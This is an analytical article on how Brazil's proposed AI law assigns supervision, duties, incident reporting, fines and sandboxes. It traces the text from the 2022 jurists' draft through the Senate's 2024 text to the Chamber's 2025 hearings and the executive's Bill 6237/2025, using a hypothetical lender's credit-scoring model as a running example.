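# Supervision, sanctions and sandboxes in the Brazilian jurists' AI draft chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

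## December 2022: company duties, incident reports, fines and sandboxes in the draft

In 2022 a commission of 18 jurists, chaired by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, drafted a law on artificial intelligence for the Senate. The commission delivered its text of just over 40 articles, known here as the jurists' draft, on 6 December 2022. The draft left the executive to name the authority that would supervise AI, and it relies mainly on duties for companies. Those duties fall on suppliers, which develop an AI system for the market or for their own service, and on operators, which use one professionally. Both have extra duties when the system is high-risk, meaning that the draft lists its purpose as one that calls for more care.

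Suppose a consumer lender builds a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. Because the lender developed the model for its own service and also uses it, it is both supplier and operator. Article 17 lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the heavier set of duties applies.

The articles are in the commission's report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). They can also be checked in the bill that followed, Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), which kept them with small edits. The lender is fictional, but Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for a Brazilian coalition of digital rights groups, point to real cases of discrimination in the country's credit models.

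### Duties for every system, and the additions for high-risk ones

Article 19 requires suppliers and operators of any AI system, even a chatbot that gives branch opening hours, to set up internal governance. This must cover at least transparency, bias, lawful use of personal data, the handling of training and test data, and security. These duties apply from the first design until the company retires the system. Article 20 adds further duties for high-risk systems.

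| Matter | Any system (Article 19) | Added for a high-risk system (Article 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Openness about governance measures | A record of how the system works and of the decisions behind it, at every stage of its life |
| Logs | No specific duty | Automatic records of operation, good enough to check accuracy and detect discrimination |
| Testing | Proper separation of training, validation and test data | Tests of robustness, accuracy, precision and coverage, suited to the sector |
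| Bias | Data management to prevent discriminatory bias | Checks for human bias in data collection, for gaps in data on affected groups and for structural social bias; an inclusive development team |
| Explainability | Clear notice that a person is dealing with AI | A general account of the model's logic and, on request, help in interpreting a particular result, within the limits of trade secrecy |
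| Human oversight | No specific duty | Overseers who can understand the system, override its results and stop it |

The lender would probably have to do the most new work on logging and human oversight. It has to keep records that would let someone check later whether the model treated two groups of applicants differently. Its credit officers have to know that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. They also need the power to disregard or reverse a score, because only letting them confirm it would not satisfy Article 20.

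The lender must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's risks, benefits and safeguards (Articles 22 to 26). The assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and must be functionally independent. They may be employees, unless the competent authority (the federal body that would enforce the law) decides that cases of this kind need an outside team or audit.

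The impact assessment has four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, mitigating them, and monitoring. The team records the known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, the likelihood and severity of bad outcomes, the number of people they could affect, how the model works, and the test results, with special attention to discrimination. It must also state and justify the risk that remains after mitigation. Where harm could be irreversible or hard to reverse, the team must weigh even incomplete or speculative evidence.

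The lender then sends this assessment and its earlier risk classification to the authority. It publishes the assessment's conclusions, minus trade secrets, and updates the assessment for as long as the model is in use, consulting interested parties each time. In its explanatory statement in the Senado Federal's report, the commission justifies publication on the ground that one of the regulation's main aims was to reduce the gap in information between companies and everyone else.

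Article 22 sets no date for the first assessment, although the classification that triggers it must come before the system goes into service. Two largely overlapping paragraphs let the authority decide how often the assessment must be updated.

A more serious gap is that the draft has no explicit rule for private companies when the assessment finds a risk they cannot fix. Under Article 21, public bodies must stop using a system if they can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce the risk. They must also hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system. The lender would have to rely on Article 12, which forbids systems that may lead to unlawful discrimination, and judge for itself whether the remaining risk falls under that ban.

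### Voluntary codes

Article 30 lets companies write codes of good practice, alone or through an association. A code might cover complaints, technical standards, internal supervision and risk control. A company may also adopt a governance programme, scaled to its size and the harm it could do, with a plan for reversing bad results. Both are optional and closely follow Article 50 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Planalto, 2018).

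The commission added a firmer incentive to adopt a code. The authority may treat voluntary adherence as a sign of good faith and must consider it when setting a penalty. It may also create a procedure for checking codes against the law and approving them.

If Brazil's lenders agreed on a code for credit models and our lender joined, that could count somewhat in its favor in a later case. It might count more than once, since the sentencing criteria list good faith, effective implementation of a code of ethics and a policy of good practice separately. But Article 30 doesn't give members immunity or create a presumption that a company following an approved code has complied with the law.

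### Two reporting rules and one discriminating model

Under Article 31, suppliers and operators report serious security incidents to the authority. The article names these triggers:

- risk to people's lives or physical integrity;
- interruption of critical infrastructure operations;
- serious damage to property or the environment;
- serious violations of fundamental rights.

The deadline is a "reasonable" time, which the authority is to define. The authority then checks how serious the incident is and can order the company to reverse or mitigate the effects. Article 48 of the LGPD sets the same open-ended deadline for data breaches, but it also requires the company to inform the people whose data are involved, while Article 31 of the draft mentions only the authority.

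Article 24, on impact assessments, contains a second reporting rule. Under §5, a company that learns of an unexpected risk to people's rights after putting a system into use must immediately report it to the authority and to the people affected.

Which rule applies if, eight months after launch, the lender's analysts find that the model rejects applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods more often than other applicants who are just as likely to repay?

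Article 24 §5 clearly applies if nobody foresaw the problem, but less clearly if the lender assessed its risks carefully. The impact assessment is supposed to give special prominence to discriminatory effects, so a careful lender will have listed discrimination as a known risk and could argue that nothing unexpected has happened. That argument is weak where the assessment recorded the risk as under control, because the failure of the safeguards is itself unexpected. Still, the wording leaves room for it, and accepting it would perversely mean that a company owed its customers less because it had foreseen the problem.

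The triggers listed in Article 31 expressly include serious violations of fundamental rights, and systematic racial discrimination in lending would probably qualify. This weakens an argument the lender's lawyers could make, that there has been no "security incident" because the term suggests a hack or a breakdown and a biased model may be running exactly as its builders intended.

The better reading is that both rules apply here, so the lender should follow the stricter one and tell the authority and the affected applicants at once. Article 31 then lets the authority order a remedy. But a grave bias that the lender had foreseen might fall under Article 31 alone, which would not require the lender to notify the rejected applicants. They could still ask for an explanation of the decisions about them, though they would have to suspect a problem first.

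### Penalties

Under Article 36 §2, the authority can take preventive measures before or during the proceedings if there are signs that the lender may cause harm that is hard to repair or may make the final decision pointless. These measures can include a coercive fine to force compliance, within the same total limit as the ordinary fine.

After proceedings in which the lender can defend itself, the authority can choose one or more of the following:

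- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the infraction;
- a ban or restriction on joining regulatory sandboxes, for up to five years;
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, temporary or permanent;
- a ban on processing particular databases.

Twelve criteria guide the choice of penalty. Some concern the gravity of the act, the harm, the gain the company made or hoped for, and whether the penalty is proportionate. Others concern the company, including its finances, record, good faith, cooperation and speed in fixing the problem. Internal safeguards, such as impact assessments, also count. The lender that reported its biased model on the first day and withdrew it would do better on several of these criteria than one that hid the finding.

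The draft sets harsher penalties for systems of excessive risk, whose use it prohibits. The authority must at least impose a fine and, if the offender is a legal entity, suspend its activities in whole or in part. The commission set no minimum amount for the fine or minimum length for the suspension, so these penalties can still be mild. They don't apply to the lender's model, because Article 14's ban on scoring people covers only universal social scores used by public authorities. Private credit scoring stays in the high-risk class.

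Article 37 requires the authority to hold a public consultation and publish its method for setting penalties before it fines anyone. The data protection precedent suggests that this can take a while. The data protection body, ANPD, approved its equivalent rulebook on calculating fines under the LGPD, the *Regulamento de Dosimetria e Aplicação de Sanções Administrativas*, in a resolution of 24 February 2023 (ANPD, 2023), four and a half years after the LGPD became law. The jurists' draft was to take effect one year after publication.

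#### How large a fine?

For a private company the fine is up to 2% of turnover in Brazil in the last financial year, excluding taxes, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction. The base can be the turnover of the whole corporate group. On the usual reading, the arithmetic for a single infraction looks like this:

| Group turnover in Brazil | 2% of turnover | Highest fine | Share of turnover |
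|---|---|---|---|
| R$1 billion | R$20 million | R$20 million | 2% |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million | 2% |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | 0.5% |

From R$2.5 billion upwards the ceiling binds, and the fine weighs less and less as the company grows.

That reading takes the R$50 million as a ceiling on the 2%. The LGPD's wording leaves almost no doubt on this point, because Article 52 gives the percentage first and then limits it to R$50 million. ANPD also describes the LGPD fine as a percentage of turnover limited to that amount. The jurists reversed the order in their Article 36, which limits the fine to R$50 million per infraction, "sendo" (roughly, "being"), for private legal entities, up to 2% of turnover. Someone could read the second half as a special rule for companies that replaces the first, which would expose the R$10 billion lender to a fine of up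 to R$200 million. BMA, a Brazilian law firm, repeated the phrase in its summary of Bill 2338 without explaining how the two halves combine.

The ceiling probably applies to everyone, including companies, though a small doubt remains. The article limits the fine "in total", a phrase that would have little effect if the largest offenders were exempt. §2, on preventive measures, also refers back to "the total limit" in that item as a single figure, with no exception for companies.

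The new order, with the R$50 million first, made it possible to fine individuals and public bodies, which can be suppliers or operators but have no turnover in the ordinary sense. That may have been the commission's purpose, though the explanatory statement doesn't give one. The LGPD exempts public bodies from fines, but the draft does not.

Two other differences would matter more to the lender than word order. The first is the turnover used to calculate the fine. Article 52 §4 of the LGPD lets the data protection body use a group's total turnover when it lacks reliable figures for the line of business where the infraction happened, which implies that turnover from that line of business is the default. The draft has no equivalent. If the lender belonged to a group with R$2 billion in turnover, including R$500 million from lending, the highest fine would be R$10 million under the LGPD's approach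 and could be R$40 million under the draft.

The second is suspension. Under the LGPD, the data protection body can suspend data processing only after imposing a milder sanction in the same case and hearing any other regulator with power to punish the company. A suspension lasts at most six months and can be renewed once. The jurists kept none of these limits. Their text provides that penalties apply gradually and requires the authority to coordinate with sector regulators such as the Central Bank, but the authority could in principle permanently shut down the lender's model as its first sanction. For a company that cannot lend without the model, this is a far bigger threat than 0.5% of turnover.

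#### Objections to the penalties

One complaint about the LGPD also applies to the draft, which caps fines per infraction rather than per case. The ANPD's first fine on a private company, in July 2023, came to R$14,400. STG News reported that this was R$7,200 each for failing to cooperate properly with the inspection and for having no data protection officer. BMA concluded that one situation can contain several infractions, so the ceiling does not limit the total.

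If the lender kept no logs, skipped the impact assessment, used a discriminatory model and failed to report it, the authority might count four infractions. The theoretical maximum is then R$200 million (2% of turnover) for the R$10 billion lender and R$80 million (8%) for the R$1 billion lender. A defender of the draft can fairly reply that likely fines are lower, because the authority has to consider proportionality and the offender's finances, and the ANPD's first fine, on a microenterprise, was not ruinous. But that reply relies heavily on the judgment of an authority that nobody had yet named.

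Another objection, which worries companies, is double punishment. The lender's discriminatory model might break the AI law, the LGPD and the consumer code at once, and Article 36 §3 expressly leaves the penalties under the other two laws in place. In *Emenda nº*, an amendment to the Senate's later version of the bill, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed that AI penalties should apply only where no other rule punishes the conduct, and that penalties for the same conduct should never be combined.

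The draft partly addresses this. One of its twelve criteria is any other administrative penalty already imposed for the same unlawful act, which is not among the LGPD's eleven. But only final penalties count, and the authority has to consider them, not deduct them. The senator's version would go too far the other way. If a minor penalty under another law were enough to block the AI law's sanctions, the lender could pay a small consumer fine and keep running its model, since only the AI authority could suspend it under Article 36.

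### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, temporary setting in which a regulator lets a firm test an innovation under special conditions. Suppose the lender wants to try scoring people with no credit history by how they pay their phone bills. Under Articles 38 and 39, it would apply to the authority with a project showing what is new about the technology or its use and what improvement it brings, such as lower costs, less risk or a benefit to consumers. It would also need an exit plan for how the project can keep operating once the authorisation ends.

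The authority may limit or interrupt the test, taking account of fundamental rights, consumer rights and the security of personal data. The lender stays liable for any damage to third parties during the test (Article 41). People wrongly denied credit because of the phone-bill model can claim compensation just as they could outside the sandbox.

The lender's burdens are fairly clear, but what it gets in return is not. Articles 38 to 41 don't identify any rule that the authority may relax. They mention an authorisation period without specifying its maximum length, and leave the procedures to later regulation.

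Brazil already had a fuller model in its startup law, Presidência da República's *Lei Complementar nº 182, de 1º de junho de 2021* (2021). It defines a sandbox as temporary authorisation under simplified conditions, and Article 11 expressly lets sector regulators suspend rules within their remit. A regulator that does so must state how it selects participants, which rules it is suspending, to what extent and for how long. The federal audit court (TCU) noted that the law does not treat the subject in depth and leaves these choices to the regulators.

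It seems the startup law could fill the gap only in part. It gives the power to set aside rules to bodies that regulate a sector, and an AI authority that covers the whole economy may not qualify. Even if it did, it could set aside only rules within its own remit. The lender's main burdens, such as the impact assessment and the logs, would be in the AI statute itself. The authority might relax its own regulations, for instance on how often to update an assessment, but it probably could not waive the assessment.

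This matters because sandboxes usually exist to relax rules. AGU's *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024), guidance from the federal Attorney General's Office, describes sandboxes as spaces where a regulator temporarily lifts rules under set conditions, and suggests advisory programmes for firms that only need help understanding the rules. It also warns about competition, since a lender in the sandbox could gain an unfair advantage over rivals that must follow every rule. AGU therefore wants participants to return to the full rules when the test ends. The exit plan in Article 39 is about keeping the project viable and does not explicitly require that return.

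Sector regulators could keep running their own sandboxes. If the lender took its phone-bill project to the Central Bank, Article 34 §2 would require only that the AI authority be told. The authority could comment on whether the test respected the law's purposes and principles, but could not veto it. The five-year ban may not cover sector regulators' sandboxes, since it applies to the sandbox regime "provided for in this law". A lender that the authority had banned for discrimination could therefore argue that the Central Bank's sandbox was still open to it.

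## 2023 to 2024: the Senate replaces the single authority with a network of regulators

In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the jurists' draft as Bill 2338, with the supervision articles almost unchanged. As in the draft, Article 32 left the executive to designate the competent authority later, so senators still had to work out who should supervise AI.

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee, chaired by Carlos Viana, to examine the bill and the Senate's other AI proposals. Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins, became rapporteur, the member who writes the text that the others vote on. The committee heard 83 speakers in 14 sessions that October and November, according to *Parecer*, his June 2024 report (Gomes, 2024). One hearing dealt with whether regulation should be centralised or decentralised, and sectoral or unified.

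The committee was considering two bills with opposite models of regulation, which Gomes had to merge. Bill 2338 provided for one authority for the whole economy. Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies had already passed, left regulation to the existing oversight bodies in each field (Article 8).

### The ANPD's case for itself

The ANPD sought the role of AI regulator early. In an analysis of 6 July 2023, it identified three areas where Bill 2338 overlaps with the LGPD: people's rights, the classification of high-risk systems, and governance. It considered itself a key authority for AI because it already protects privacy and personal data.

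The consumer lender from the jurists' draft illustrates the overlap. Its credit model uses personal data, and Article 20 of the LGPD already lets applicants ask for a review of automated decisions about their credit profile. If a separate AI authority also handled a credit refusal under the new law, the lender might get two sets of instructions about one model.

ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), a set of proposals sent to the committee in May 2024, also argues that AI crosses the borders between sectors, so a coordinator is needed to harmonise the rules. If one body has the final say on what the law means, a citizen's rights won't change completely from one industry to the next.

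The overlap argument is strong for systems that evaluate people, such as credit scoring and recruitment. It is much weaker for systems such as software that controls an electricity grid, which can be dangerous without processing anyone's personal data. The coordination argument would support any central body, including a new one. The case for choosing the ANPD is mostly practical, because it already existed and had experience applying a general law to both companies and the state.

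Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD director, had also sat on the jurists' commission, so the ANPD had first-hand knowledge of the draft. But the text the commission jointly adopted did not name an authority, so the ANPD's bid for the role can't be attributed to the commission.

### Objections, and the replies to them

Banks, fintechs, health insurers and retailers argued for sector regulators. Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records that Gomes thanked their associations for doing so when he presented his first text on 24 April 2024. He said nobody was better placed than the Central Bank to regulate AI in finance, or than Anatel in telecommunications. This is hard to dispute, since a bank supervisor knows what a credit model is for and how lenders behave when a rule costs them money.

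Gomes himself replied in the same speech that AI also reaches activities that no agency regulates, and that the technology needs coordination across all of them. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, has no sector regulator equivalent to the Central Bank, so under a purely sectoral law it might have no AI supervisor.

Some critics objected to the amount of regulation rather than the supervisor. Gomes's June report acknowledges that the federal audit court had warned of excessive or premature rules. IAB's *Parecer*, an opinion from a learned society of Brazilian lawyers, raises the danger of blocking innovation and of legislating on something people don't yet understand. Gomes answered in April that regulating AI was not urgent, but protecting citizens' rights was. This is a rather weak reply to the charge of prematurity, since a badly timed rule can fail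 to protect anyone. He answered the charge better through later concessions. By November he had exempted most research and testing before a system reaches the market, and had left more of the detail to regulations, which are easier to change than a statute.

Industry also wanted some regulation. FIEMG (2025), a study by the industry federation of Minas Gerais, describes the lack of a specific framework as a source of legal uncertainty and calls for clear rules that leave room for innovation.

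The April text gave the coordinating authority full powers only where an activity had neither a sector regulator nor an accredited self-regulatory body. An accredited industry association could therefore have limited the authority's powers. The ANPD wanted the exception for self-regulatory bodies deleted, arguing that self-regulation should complement state regulation and never obstruct it. That seems right for a law whose penalties exist partly for companies that ignore their own codes.

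The consumer group Idec (2024) objected in May that the law had to define the competent authority and its powers. A statute that creates duties but postpones the choice of enforcer can go unenforced for a long time. Gomes met this objection in June by naming the ANPD as the authority.

It was still unclear whether the ANPD was strong enough. In April Gomes had welcomed the executive's request to give it the role, on condition that it was "reconfigured and strengthened". He saw no means of creating a new body and cited the Netherlands as a country that had built on an existing one. The ANPD's own May proposals also asked for freedom from hierarchical control, administrative and financial autonomy, and fixed terms for its directors. The ANPD reasonably pointed out that it would have to regulate the public sector too, and this would be hard to do if ministries could give it orders.

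### April 2024: a network with an unnamed coordinator

The April text already contained the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network in which sector regulators keep their fields and a competent authority coordinates them. Gomes promised that it would not give anyone a regulatory "monopoly". The executive would still choose the coordinator. Article 69 referred to a deadline for that choice but did not specify its length. The ANPD proposed 180 days from publication, so that the law would not take full effect without a coordinator.

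For the lender, which answers to the Central Bank, and for the recruitment software company, which has no sector regulator, the April text divided the work roughly like this:

| Task | Lender | Recruitment software company |
|---|---|---|
| General binding rules | Coordinating authority, with the other regulators | Coordinating authority, with the other regulators |
| Technical rules for the field | Central Bank, after a non-binding opinion from the coordinating authority | Coordinating authority |
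| Inspection | Mainly the Central Bank, within its existing remit | Coordinating authority |
| Fines under the AI law | Unclear: Articles 41 and 45 point in different directions | Coordinating authority |

It was unclear who would punish a lender. Article 41 gave the coordinating authority "full" power to make rules and punish only where no sector regulator existed, which suggests that the Central Bank would punish the lender. But Article 45 listed the penalties as ones that the competent authority applies, and mentioned no other body.

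The April text also changed how the lender would become subject to heavy duties. The jurists had put credit scoring directly on the high-risk list. Article 63 of the April text instead required the SIA to regulate high-risk systems, taking into account a list of uses that included credit rating. Sector regulators could set exceptions to that list for their own markets. Idec saw this as a gap and asked for credit scoring to count as high-risk. The concern is reasonable, because a regulator close to the banks might decide how many duties apply to their models.

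### May 2024: the ANPD asks for more

The ANPD supported the hybrid model and said its own earlier work had laid the basis for one. But its amendments would have moved the network back towards a single authority.

- Only the competent authority could apply the law's penalties. It would have to hear the sector regulator before the gravest ones, such as suspending a system.
- On AI, its powers would prevail over the related powers of other public bodies.
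- It would have the final administrative say on interpreting the law and on cases that the law did not foresee.
- It would regulate the high-risk category in collaboration with the others, and the April list in Article 63, with its sectoral exceptions, would disappear.

Under this version the Central Bank would still be consulted about the lender, but the ANPD would decide whether to fine it. The ANPD argued that separating "full" from "partial" powers would be hard in practice and would leave companies unsure whom to obey. That is a fair criticism of the April text, but the remedy goes well beyond clarifying the boundary, because it settles nearly every dispute in the ANPD's favour.

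It also asked for limits on its own rulemaking. Before issuing rules, it would have to hold a public hearing and study their likely impact, in addition to the public consultation already in the text. It wanted permission to handle complaints in batches, warning that people would otherwise expect an institution on the scale of the courts that answered every complaint individually.

### June to November: the ANPD gets the title, sector regulators get more of the power

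Gomes presented new reports on 7 and 18 June. The consolidated text of 18 June made the ANPD the competent authority and coordinator of the SIA, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024). It was also meant to reduce the differences in treatment between sectors with and without a regulator. A further version followed on 4 July, but the committee put off its vote on 9 July and held another hearing in September, this time on self-regulation and good practice.

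In the version of 28 November, Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* defines the SIA as a system whose members have no hierarchical ties (Article 4, X), which is hard to reconcile with the ANPD's wish for powers that prevail over everyone else's. The competent authority has technical and decision-making autonomy but no longer has the financial autonomy included in the April definition, a worrying omission for a body about to regulate AI across the whole economy.

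Sector regulators gained the power to decide, within the authority's general rules, when a company could simplify or skip the initial risk classification. They also gained a bigger role in regulating algorithmic impact assessments, and the authority could issue guidelines on people's rights only in formal cooperation with them. The authority could still reclassify a system or order an impact assessment, in collaboration with the sector regulators.

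In practice, the lender would deal mostly with the Central Bank, while the ANPD would set the common framework. The recruitment software company would deal with the ANPD on everything. This division is sensible if the two bodies cooperate. If they disagree about whether a credit model discriminates, a coordinator without authority over the other members may have to rely on persuasion.

Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have made sector regulators responsible for the impact study for defining and regulating high-risk AI, because he considered their role large enough already. In May, the ANPD had suggested making impact studies compulsory for the competent authority's rules. Gomes refused this too, arguing that the SIA could handle it.

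### The vote of 10 December 2024

On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the November text despite what the organisation saw as setbacks for workers' rights. The organisation was also alarmed by pressure from powerful parts of industry in the final days. Gomes revised the text again on 3 and 5 December, and the committee approved it on the 5th. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) thought the bill had a strong chance of passing in the plenary.

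Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee dealt with almost 200 amendments and approved the bill without a recorded count after a deal between the party blocs. The plenary passed it on 10 December. Senators had filed 45 more amendments in the plenary, but 14 were withdrawn by their author and the rest were rejected. Four senators voted against the bill: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The plenary also adjusted the wording of Article 44.

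The table compares the jurists' draft with the text the Senate settled on. The details of the risk classification, incident reports and sandboxes in the 2024 column come from the 28 November version.

| Matter | Jurists' draft, 2022 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One competent authority, which the executive designates (Article 32) | The ANPD coordinates the SIA; sector regulators are not subordinate to it (Article 4, X) |
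| Governance duties and codes | Compulsory risk classification; duties in Articles 19 and 20; voluntary codes in Article 30 | Risk classification becomes a voluntary good practice (Article 12); separate duties for developers and those who apply a system; a role for certification bodies |
| Incident reports | Report to the competent authority within a "reasonable" time (Article 31) | A larger role for sector regulators in receiving and handling reports |
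| Fines | Up to R$50 million per infraction, or 2% of turnover for companies (Article 36) | The same two figures, R$50 million and 2% of turnover (Article 50) |
| Sandboxes | Run by the authority; it must be told about sector regulators' own (Articles 34 and 38 to 41) | Special conditions for testing over a limited time (Article 4, XVIII); simplified regimes may relax duties under the law (Article 1, §2) |

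The change to risk classification is probably the biggest for companies. The jurists wanted every supplier to classify a system before it went into service. Under the November text this is optional, but a lender that classifies its system, for example, can have that count in its favour when a regulator sets a penalty or schedules a conformity check. If it doesn't, the ANPD or the Central Bank can demand the classification later. Gomes described the result as regulation more after the event than before it. This spares the suppliers of thousands of harmless systems some paperwork, but a regulator has to notice the dangerous ones, and the ANPD would have to look for them in every part of the economy that has no regulator of its own.

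Senator Mara Gabrilli had proposed that a company with a sector regulator should report incidents once, following that regulator's requirements. Gomes accepted her amendment in part and strengthened the sector regulators' role. Ideally, the lender with the discriminatory model would then file one report instead of two, but this would help the rejected applicants only if someone were also required to tell them about the incident.

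The figures for the fines stayed the same through two years of negotiation, and it apparently remained unclear how they combine. Dannemann Siemsen's *Approval of the Artifcial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, a law firm's summary, gives the maximum as R$50 million "or" 2% of turnover. Gomes also rejected repeated attempts to stop penalties under different laws from being added together.

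The sandbox provisions improved the most. In May, the ANPD had complained that the April definition called a sandbox merely a "process", and it proposed wording close to that of Brazil's startup law. The November definition follows that proposal closely, describing a sandbox as special conditions, for a limited time, for developing, training, validating and testing an innovative system. Separately, Article 1 lets the SIA create simplified regimes that relax obligations in the law itself, including for innovation and research projects. The jurists' draft did not clearly grant such a power. If the lender's phone-bill project qualified, regulators could offer it some relief from the law's duties, though they would first have to write the rules for doing so.

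## 2025 to 2026: the Chamber, the government's bill and the unsettled choice of supervisor

The Senate's text went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in May 2025. Luísa Canziani chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy for Paraíba, became its rapporteur. The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September. The first dealt only with the work plan, and outside speakers appeared at the other 11.

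Companies and their associations supplied 33.1% of the speakers at the public hearings of the Chamber's special committee on AI, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%, according to *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). The 6 August hearing on governance had seven speakers, none of them academics. Three came from bodies with a stake in the choice of supervisor (the Central Bank, Anatel and the ANPD) and two from the associations of banks and insurers. The others were from the Ministry of Justice and ITS Rio, a research institute.

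Speakers at the hearings disagreed about whether Brazil needed a new AI regulator. Supporters feared that the ANPD and other existing bodies would be overloaded and would interfere with each other. Opponents replied that using existing bodies would be cheaper, more efficient and legally safer. Overload is a fair argument for a new body, but interference is not, because a new regulator would still share oversight of a consumer lender with the Central Bank and oversight of the lender's data with the ANPD.

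### Sector regulators or a common coordinator

The sharpest exchange came on 16 September, when Dora Kaufman, a researcher on the social effects of AI, argued for sector regulators. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, records her argument. She said that risk classification, impact assessments, human oversight and sandboxes all require knowledge of the field where a company uses the system, and that neither the ANPD nor any other central agency could have that knowledge for the whole economy. Yet she read the Senate's text as giving the ANPD power to make decisions, well beyond a coordinating role.

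She wanted sector regulators to have final authority in their own fields, and ministries to regulate everything else through new departments. The SIA would share good practice and harmonise rules. Its members would elect a coordinator from among themselves for a two-year term.

Alexandre Freire, a member of Anatel's board, also asked the committee to drop the idea of a single supervisory authority. He thought only a sector regulator would know the right moment to act. He gave the example of data centres, which concern the telecommunications, electricity and water agencies at once, so none of them can regulate data centres alone. The example also supports the case for a single authority, because somebody has to bring the three agencies together. Freire answered that the law on regulatory agencies already lets them issue joint rules, which works if the agencies agree.

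Kaufman's proposal suits the lender, whose regulator knows credit well, but is much less convincing for the company that sells recruitment software. Presumably the Ministry of Labour would have to build a department to supervise that company, and a ministry answers to the government of the day. Renan Gaya, an official at the Ministry of Management, told the same hearing that 42 public bodies were running 117 AI tools, while only eight bodies had set guidelines on AI. Ministries in that position seem unlikely to become competent AI regulators quickly.

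Data Privacy Brasil, which had backed the Senate's text in 2024, defended a coordinator with real powers. The longest chapter of its October 2025 proposals for redrafting the bill is on the SIA. It also commissioned a legal opinion from the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), which accepts much of Kaufman's premise. The opinion argues that no "super agency" would have the expertise or the budget to cover AI uses as varied as monitoring dams, reading medical tests and controlling motorway traffic, and that companies might capture such an agency.

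Palma concludes that the network therefore needs a dedicated coordinator. The ANPD would write general rules that bind the whole system, so that people have the same minimum rights and procedures everywhere. Sector regulators would write the specific rules for their fields, and the ANPD would act in those fields only in exceptional cases.

Kaufman and Palma both want the Central Bank to regulate the lender's model, but they disagree about whether an outside body should be able to set rules the Central Bank must follow. Palma has the better argument, at least for a law about fundamental rights. A rejected loan applicant and a rejected job applicant should be able to get an explanation on roughly the same terms, and a coordinator that can only circulate good practice can't guarantee that.

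Ribeiro seemed to share the concern. He told the hearing that the law had to make clear "who is in charge", because a weak coordinator might achieve nothing in the grey areas between agencies. He suggested a council with decision-making powers in which the agencies would take turns. This would give the centre more authority than Kaufman's version, but a body with rotating members may struggle to build expertise.

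Two other proposals from that hearing would affect how much a supervisor could do. Gaya wanted to reverse the Senate's decision to make the initial risk assessment voluntary. The assessment would be compulsory again, in a simplified form, with an official method within two years of the law's publication. Alexandre Amorim, the head of the state data-processing company Serpro, suggested a "provisional SIA" that would start work early and run trials. Ribeiro, who regarded two years to implement the law as an eternity for AI, asked for details.

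### Can a residual regulator bind the others?

Article 47 of the Senate's text makes the ANPD the residual regulator, covering only what the Central Bank, Anatel and other bodies do not regulate. This makes it unclear on what legal basis the ANPD could write rules for those bodies.

Data Privacy Brasil put a version of this question to Palma, whose answer relies on two separate powers. Article 47 gives the ANPD a residual role, which covers the gaps. Article 46 lets it issue general rules on AI for the whole country, while sector regulators issue the specific ones. The Central Bank would therefore be bound by the ANPD's rules under Article 46, not because of the ANPD's residual role. This would not make the Central Bank subordinate to the ANPD, since a duty to follow general rules doesn't imply that the ANPD could give orders in a particular case or reverse a fine.

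This seems legally correct, because one statute can give a body two powers of different scope, and calling one "residual" does not narrow the other.

The practical difficulty is deciding when a rule is general. An ANPD requirement that every impact assessment compare results between racial groups would plainly be general, while a rule on which repayment data a lender must use for the comparison would plainly be specific. A maximum permitted gap between groups, applying to both credit and recruitment, would be harder to classify. The ANPD could call it a minimum standard of equality, and the Central Bank could reply that the right figure depends on how lending works.

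Palma found that the bill's wording made such disputes more likely, because it used several expressions for rules with the same effect. Palma proposed calling all these binding rules "general rules" and keeping "guidelines" for non-binding recommendations. The opinion also proposed a shared agenda of planned rules, coordinated decisions and a way of resolving conflicts between regulators. The last is probably the most useful, because clearer definitions won't settle a dispute between two agencies that each believe they have authority over the subject.

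Kaufman's side has reason to worry about one part of the opinion, in which Palma also wants the ANPD, as residual regulator, to monitor the soundness of the whole system and take the most urgent measures to protect rights. If the Central Bank were slow to deal with the lender's discriminatory model, the ANPD might step in. There is a good case for such a backstop, but "residual" is a misleading name for a power over regulated sectors. Congress would need to spell out when the ANPD could use it.

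### The executive's bill of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 the presidency sent Congress Message 1.845 with a separate bill to establish the system. The bill became Bill 6237/2025. Four days later Marques Junior (2025), a director of the lawyers' society IAB, reproduced the text and asked for a legal opinion on it, noting that it changed what Bill 2338 provided.

The system keeps the initials SIA but adds "development" to its name. A new body, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), sits above the ANPD, the sector regulators, two advisory committees and the bodies that carry out national AI policy. The council's members are the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD.

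| Matter | Senate text, 2024 | Executive's bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest body | The ANPD, as competent authority and coordinator | The CBIA, with the ANPD as one member |
| General binding rules | The ANPD | The ANPD, which also implements the CBIA's strategic guidelines |
| Fields with no regulator | The ANPD | The ANPD |
| Sector regulators in the system | Federal bodies that already regulate a sector | Those that the executive names by decree or similar act |
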